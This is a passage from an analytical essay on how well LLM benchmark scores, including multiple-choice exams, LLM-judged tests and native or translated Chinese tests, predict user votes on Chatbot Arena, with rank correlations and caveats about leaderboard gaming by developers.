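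The multiple-choice questions also agree better with users' votes when models are compared by rank. CLOSE puts the five models behind the published figures in exactly the same order as the votes (rho = 1), while each part of OPEN swaps one pair (rho = 0.9). The exact match is not strong evidence for CLOSE, since ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM-130B and Ziya-13B score within a point of one another on it. Still, the result weakens the claim that only the open-ended questions track what users want.

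The statistical tests in the paper don't help much either. With five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation for the follow-up questions was significant at 0.899 and the one for the first questions was not at 0.875, but the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.99 for the follow-ups and from −0.29 to 0.99 for CLOSE. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 would take around 50 models, or fewer if both correlations were measured on the same models.

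The mixture also had an advantage because Xu and colleagues chose its weights to fit the votes for the same five models. The permitted mixtures included 100% follow-ups, so the best mixture could not do worse than the follow-ups alone. A fair test would fix the weights first and then predict the votes for other models.

The study does give a few reasons to distrust multiple choice for particular skills. Claude-instant answered only 20% of the multiple-choice programming questions correctly (6 of 30), below the 25% expected from guessing, yet it won or tied 97.6% of the users' votes on programming requests (probably 40 of 41). That difference is too large to be just noise, so multiple-choice questions about code are evidently a poor test of how well a model writes it. Beyond that, the study supports only the modest conclusion that MiniMax was good and Ziya and MOSS were weak, whether judged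 by GPT-4, users' votes or multiple-choice scores.

### Vicuna's judged quality and its exam scores

A better-known disagreement between a judge and an exam involved Vicuna-13B, a small open model released in 2023. Its developers had trained Meta's LLaMA further on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and they announced that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. Zhong and colleagues tested Vicuna on AGIEval, where it averaged about 24% with no examples in the prompt, compared with about 43% for ChatGPT. Guessing would give roughly 20%, because some tasks have five options, several correct answers or no options at all. On this evidence, Vicuna had very little of the knowledge and reasoning that AGIEval requires.

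The two results are compatible. The 90% figure is a ratio of grades, so a model that gets 8.1 out of 10 where ChatGPT gets 9 has "90% of its quality", however many facts it gets wrong. Most everyday requests are much easier than a law exam. A model trained on ChatGPT's conversations will also sound like ChatGPT, and a judge that can't easily check the facts may grade it higher for that. Part of the gap on AGIEval could also come from replies in the wrong format, a common problem for small models in 2023.

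Users seem to have seen Vicuna much as GPT-4 did. On Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, a larger version, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1090 in May 2024, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, had 1102. If one model's rating is D points above another's, its expected share of wins is

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

GPT-3.5-Turbo's arena rating was 12 points higher than Vicuna-33B's, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.7%, so voters barely preferred it. On a selection of MMLU questions, however, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 74.5% and Vicuna-33B 59.2%. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports both sets of figures and provides the broadest comparison of exam scores with arena votes.

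### Exam scores and Chatbot Arena

For each benchmark, Ni and colleagues took scores from a single independent leaderboard and ignored developers' own published figures. They calculated the rank correlation between these scores and arena ratings as of 1 May 2024.

| Test | How it is scored | Rho with arena ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, WildBench | LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.86 |
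| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Answer key | 0.85 |
| MMLU | Answer key | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Answer key | 0.78 |
| AGIEval | Answer key | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer key | 0.50 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Answer key | 0.37 |
| SIQA (social situations) | Answer key | −0.17 |

Judged tests tracked user votes better than exams did overall, but MMLU did slightly better than MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations and an LLM judge. MMLU's 0.83 is also higher than the median rho of 0.73 that the research group Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. Epoch AI warns that such figures depend heavily on the range of models tested.

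AGIEval's 0.50 is harder to explain, because AGIEval and MMLU agreed with each other at 0.87 across 35 models. If three rankings cover the same models, any two of their correlations limit the third. For correlations a and b, the third must be at least

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

MMLU correlates at 0.87 with AGIEval and 0.83 with the arena. If all three correlations came from the same models, AGIEval's correlation with the arena could not be below 0.45, so the observed 0.50 is close to the minimum. But the models were not all the same. The arena comparison covered 18 models for MMLU, with a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.93, and 17 for AGIEval, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.79, so some of the difference may be chance. AGIEval also includes competition mathematics from MATH, which had the same low correlation, and it was tested without examples in the prompt, while MMLU was tested with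 five.

Ni and colleagues found that the choice of questions strongly affects how well a benchmark agrees with the arena ratings. They collected questions that people had written on the web and matched each with the most similar question from a pool of existing benchmarks. The AGIEval questions selected this way had a rho of 0.90 with the arena ratings, up from 0.50 for the original benchmark, and MMLU's rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The full mixture, MixEval, reached 0.93, and a harder subset reached 0.96. Testing a model on the subset cost about $0.60, whereas collecting enough arena votes for one model would cost about $2,900 at the usual rates for small online jobs.

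Better question selection explains only part of the improvement, because Ni and colleagues also tested models on the selected questions themselves and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to read the replies, while the original scores came from other people's leaderboards. Still, mixtures of questions from the same benchmarks did clearly worse when the questions weren't matched to web questions. Exam questions can evidently predict votes quite well if they resemble something a person might ask.

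#### The top of the table, and the Qwen models

The high correlations again depend on weak models. The paper lists arena ratings from 27 May 2024 for 34 of the chat models that Ni and colleagues tested. Ranking those by their scores on the selected MMLU questions gives a rho of 0.92 with the ratings. For the ten models with the highest ratings, the squared rank differences add up to 56, and

rho = 1 − (6 × 56)/(10 × 99) = 0.66

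Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked second among the ten models in the votes but seventh on the exam questions, and Qwen-Max ranked ninth in the votes but fifth on the exam questions.

Qwen-Max was no exception among Alibaba's models. All five Qwen models with arena ratings ranked higher on the exam questions than in the votes:

| Model | Rank on MMLU questions, of 34 | Rank in arena votes, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
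| Qwen-Max-0428 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 8 | 15.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 11 | 18 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 28 | 33 |

By contrast, Llama-3-8B ranked higher in the votes (12th) than on the questions (21st), as did Claude 3 Sonnet (7th and 17th). Alibaba's training may have given more weight to exam material, or the arena's mostly English-speaking voters may have preferred the style of the American models. The five Qwen models share data and methods, so they count as little more than one observation. Still, anyone comparing a Chinese model with an American one on exam scores alone in 2024 would probably have overestimated how well the Chinese model would do with these voters.

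Ni and colleagues also compared base models with the chat models made from them, and the two sets of MixEval scores correlated with a rho of 0.95. This gives some support to Huang and colleagues' defence of C-Eval, that a base model's exam score indicates what it could become after further training. The test is incomplete because Ni and colleagues measured both versions with exam-style questions and did not collect votes for the base models.

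### Native and translated tests in Chinese

C-Eval's makers argued that a translated English exam can't replace a native Chinese one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They ran 30 models on benchmarks in five languages and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with arena ratings as of 30 December 2024. The benchmarks included CMMLU, the other widely used Chinese exam set, but not C-Eval.

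| Test in Chinese | Origin | Rho with arena ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translated | 0.855 |
| ARC (school science) | Machine-translated | 0.818 |
| CMMLU | Native Chinese exams | 0.682 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Machine-translated | 0.547 |
| GlobalMMLU | MMLU translated by people | 0.487 |
| MMLU | Machine-translated | 0.473 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Translated | 0.233 |
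| XQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | Translated | 0.110 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that localised benchmarks are crucial, because CMMLU did much better than either version of MMLU. With 30 models, the intervals are about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and about 0.14 to 0.71 for machine-translated MMLU. The difference is more certain than this overlap suggests, because all the tests ranked the same models, but its size is not well established.

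The same results count against a general preference for native tests. Two translated tests, one in mathematics and one in science, agreed with the votes more closely than CMMLU did. What a test covers seems to matter at least as much as whether it was translated. CMMLU also differs from MMLU in its questions and perhaps its difficulty, so its lead can't be attributed to local content alone.

Bad translation isn't the main problem with translated MMLU either. Using human translators raised the correlation only from 0.473 to 0.487 in Chinese, and by 0.004 to 0.028 in French, German, Spanish and Russian, though Wu and colleagues stress the importance of high-quality translation. Something else must explain why these correlations are so far below the 0.83 that Ni and colleagues found for MMLU in English. Wu and colleagues' study is later and used different ratings and newer models, whose MMLU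 scores may have been closer together.

The method description also doesn't specify whether the ratings came from Chinese-speaking voters or from all voters. If Wu and colleagues used the overall ranking, Chinese users had little influence on it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chinese prompts made up 16.4% of the arena's total in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and 6.2% in January 2025. With the overall ranking, CMMLU's 0.682 would measure how well a Chinese exam predicts the preferences of mostly English- and Russian-speaking voters, which is not what a developer serving users in China wants to know.

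#### Why mathematics predicts votes

Wu and colleagues had a model sort 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, including Chinese. Writing made up 30–45% of requests in every language, and mathematics only 3–7%. The requests came from two research collections, one of them the arena's, so they may not represent the general public. Although few of the requests involved mathematics, a test of school mathematics predicted the votes better than any other test in the study.

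A test can therefore predict which models people prefer without including the tasks they ask for. This is probably because most benchmark scores share a general factor: newer and larger models tend to be better at both mathematics and writing. The prediction stops working if a developer improves one without the other. SuperCLUE's July 2026 edition tested mathematics but not creative writing, so how well it predicts preference depends on the two staying correlated.

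### How far the votes themselves can be trusted

The comparisons so far treat users' votes as the standard, but the votes also have faults. Singh and colleagues examined about two million arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before Llama 4's release.

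Choosing the best of several results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a standard error of about 11 points, and four other models ranked between them. If Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, with the same standard error, the highest rating would on average have been about two standard errors, or 22 points, above the true level. Those 22 points add only about three percentage points to the expected win rate, but they can move a model several places where ratings are close together.

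Singh and colleagues also found that developers can train models to do well in the arena. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from arena conversations, and tested them on 500 Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
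| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is the clearest evidence that preference scores and exam scores can diverge, since the base model and training procedure were the same. However, an LLM rather than people judged the answers, and the 23.5% win rate might have been higher with better material in place of the arena data. Many of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena and had complained about its treatment there. They disclose this, and another laboratory could easily repeat the experiment.

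New prompts only partly protect the arena from overfitting, because some prompts repeat. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Developers with many models on the site see more of these prompts. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Persuasiveness alone would hardly produce correlations of around 0.8 with science and mathematics tests that have fixed answers, so the leaderboards must measure something else too. But persuasiveness may well explain the differences between models of similar ability. When both models answer most requests correctly, voters have little left to judge except how the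 answers are presented.

Reported agreement between Arena-Hard and the arena varies by source. Arena-Hard's makers gave a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings from English-language votes, Ni and colleagues calculated 0.83 using every model on its leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues cite 98.6%. A developer could quote only the highest figure without lying, so readers need to know which models it covers.

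### SuperCLUE, OpenCompass and the arenas in 2026

None of the five models at the top of SuperCLUE's July and November 2026 editions appears in the academic table in OpenCompass's 2026 paper, which covers an earlier generation, so there is no rank correlation to calculate for the leading models. Treating different releases as the same model, such as Kimi-K2.5 in the table and Kimi-K3 on SuperCLUE, would allow a calculation, but the result would reflect half a year of development as well as differences between the tests.

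Even if OpenCompass had tested all 12 models in SuperCLUE's July edition, 12 models would be too few to measure precisely how far the two rankings agree. A rho of 0.7, for example, would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9.

SuperCLUE and the English-only OpenCompass average both test mathematics, science, programming and following precise instructions, so a model that is strong on one should usually be strong on the other. But SuperCLUE also tests planning and avoiding hallucinations, which the OpenCompass average does not test directly. These differences could easily reverse the order of models that score within a few points of each other.

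The two organisations' agent tests agree on one result, the order of Kimi and Qwen models on programming work. In July 2026, SuperCLUE's agentic coding task and the AgentCompass paper both put a Kimi model ahead of a Qwen model, though they tested different releases. This suggests that Moonshot's models were better than Alibaba's at such work in mid-2026, but it is little evidence of whether the overall rankings agree.

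The closest evidence for the public arenas is from 2024, when SuperCLUE's makers reported a very high correlation with Chatbot Arena. SuperCLUE's tasks and scoring have changed too much since then for that figure to still apply. A new comparison would also have to check that SuperCLUE and the arena tested the same release because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a model on the arena isn't necessarily the one the public can use under that name.
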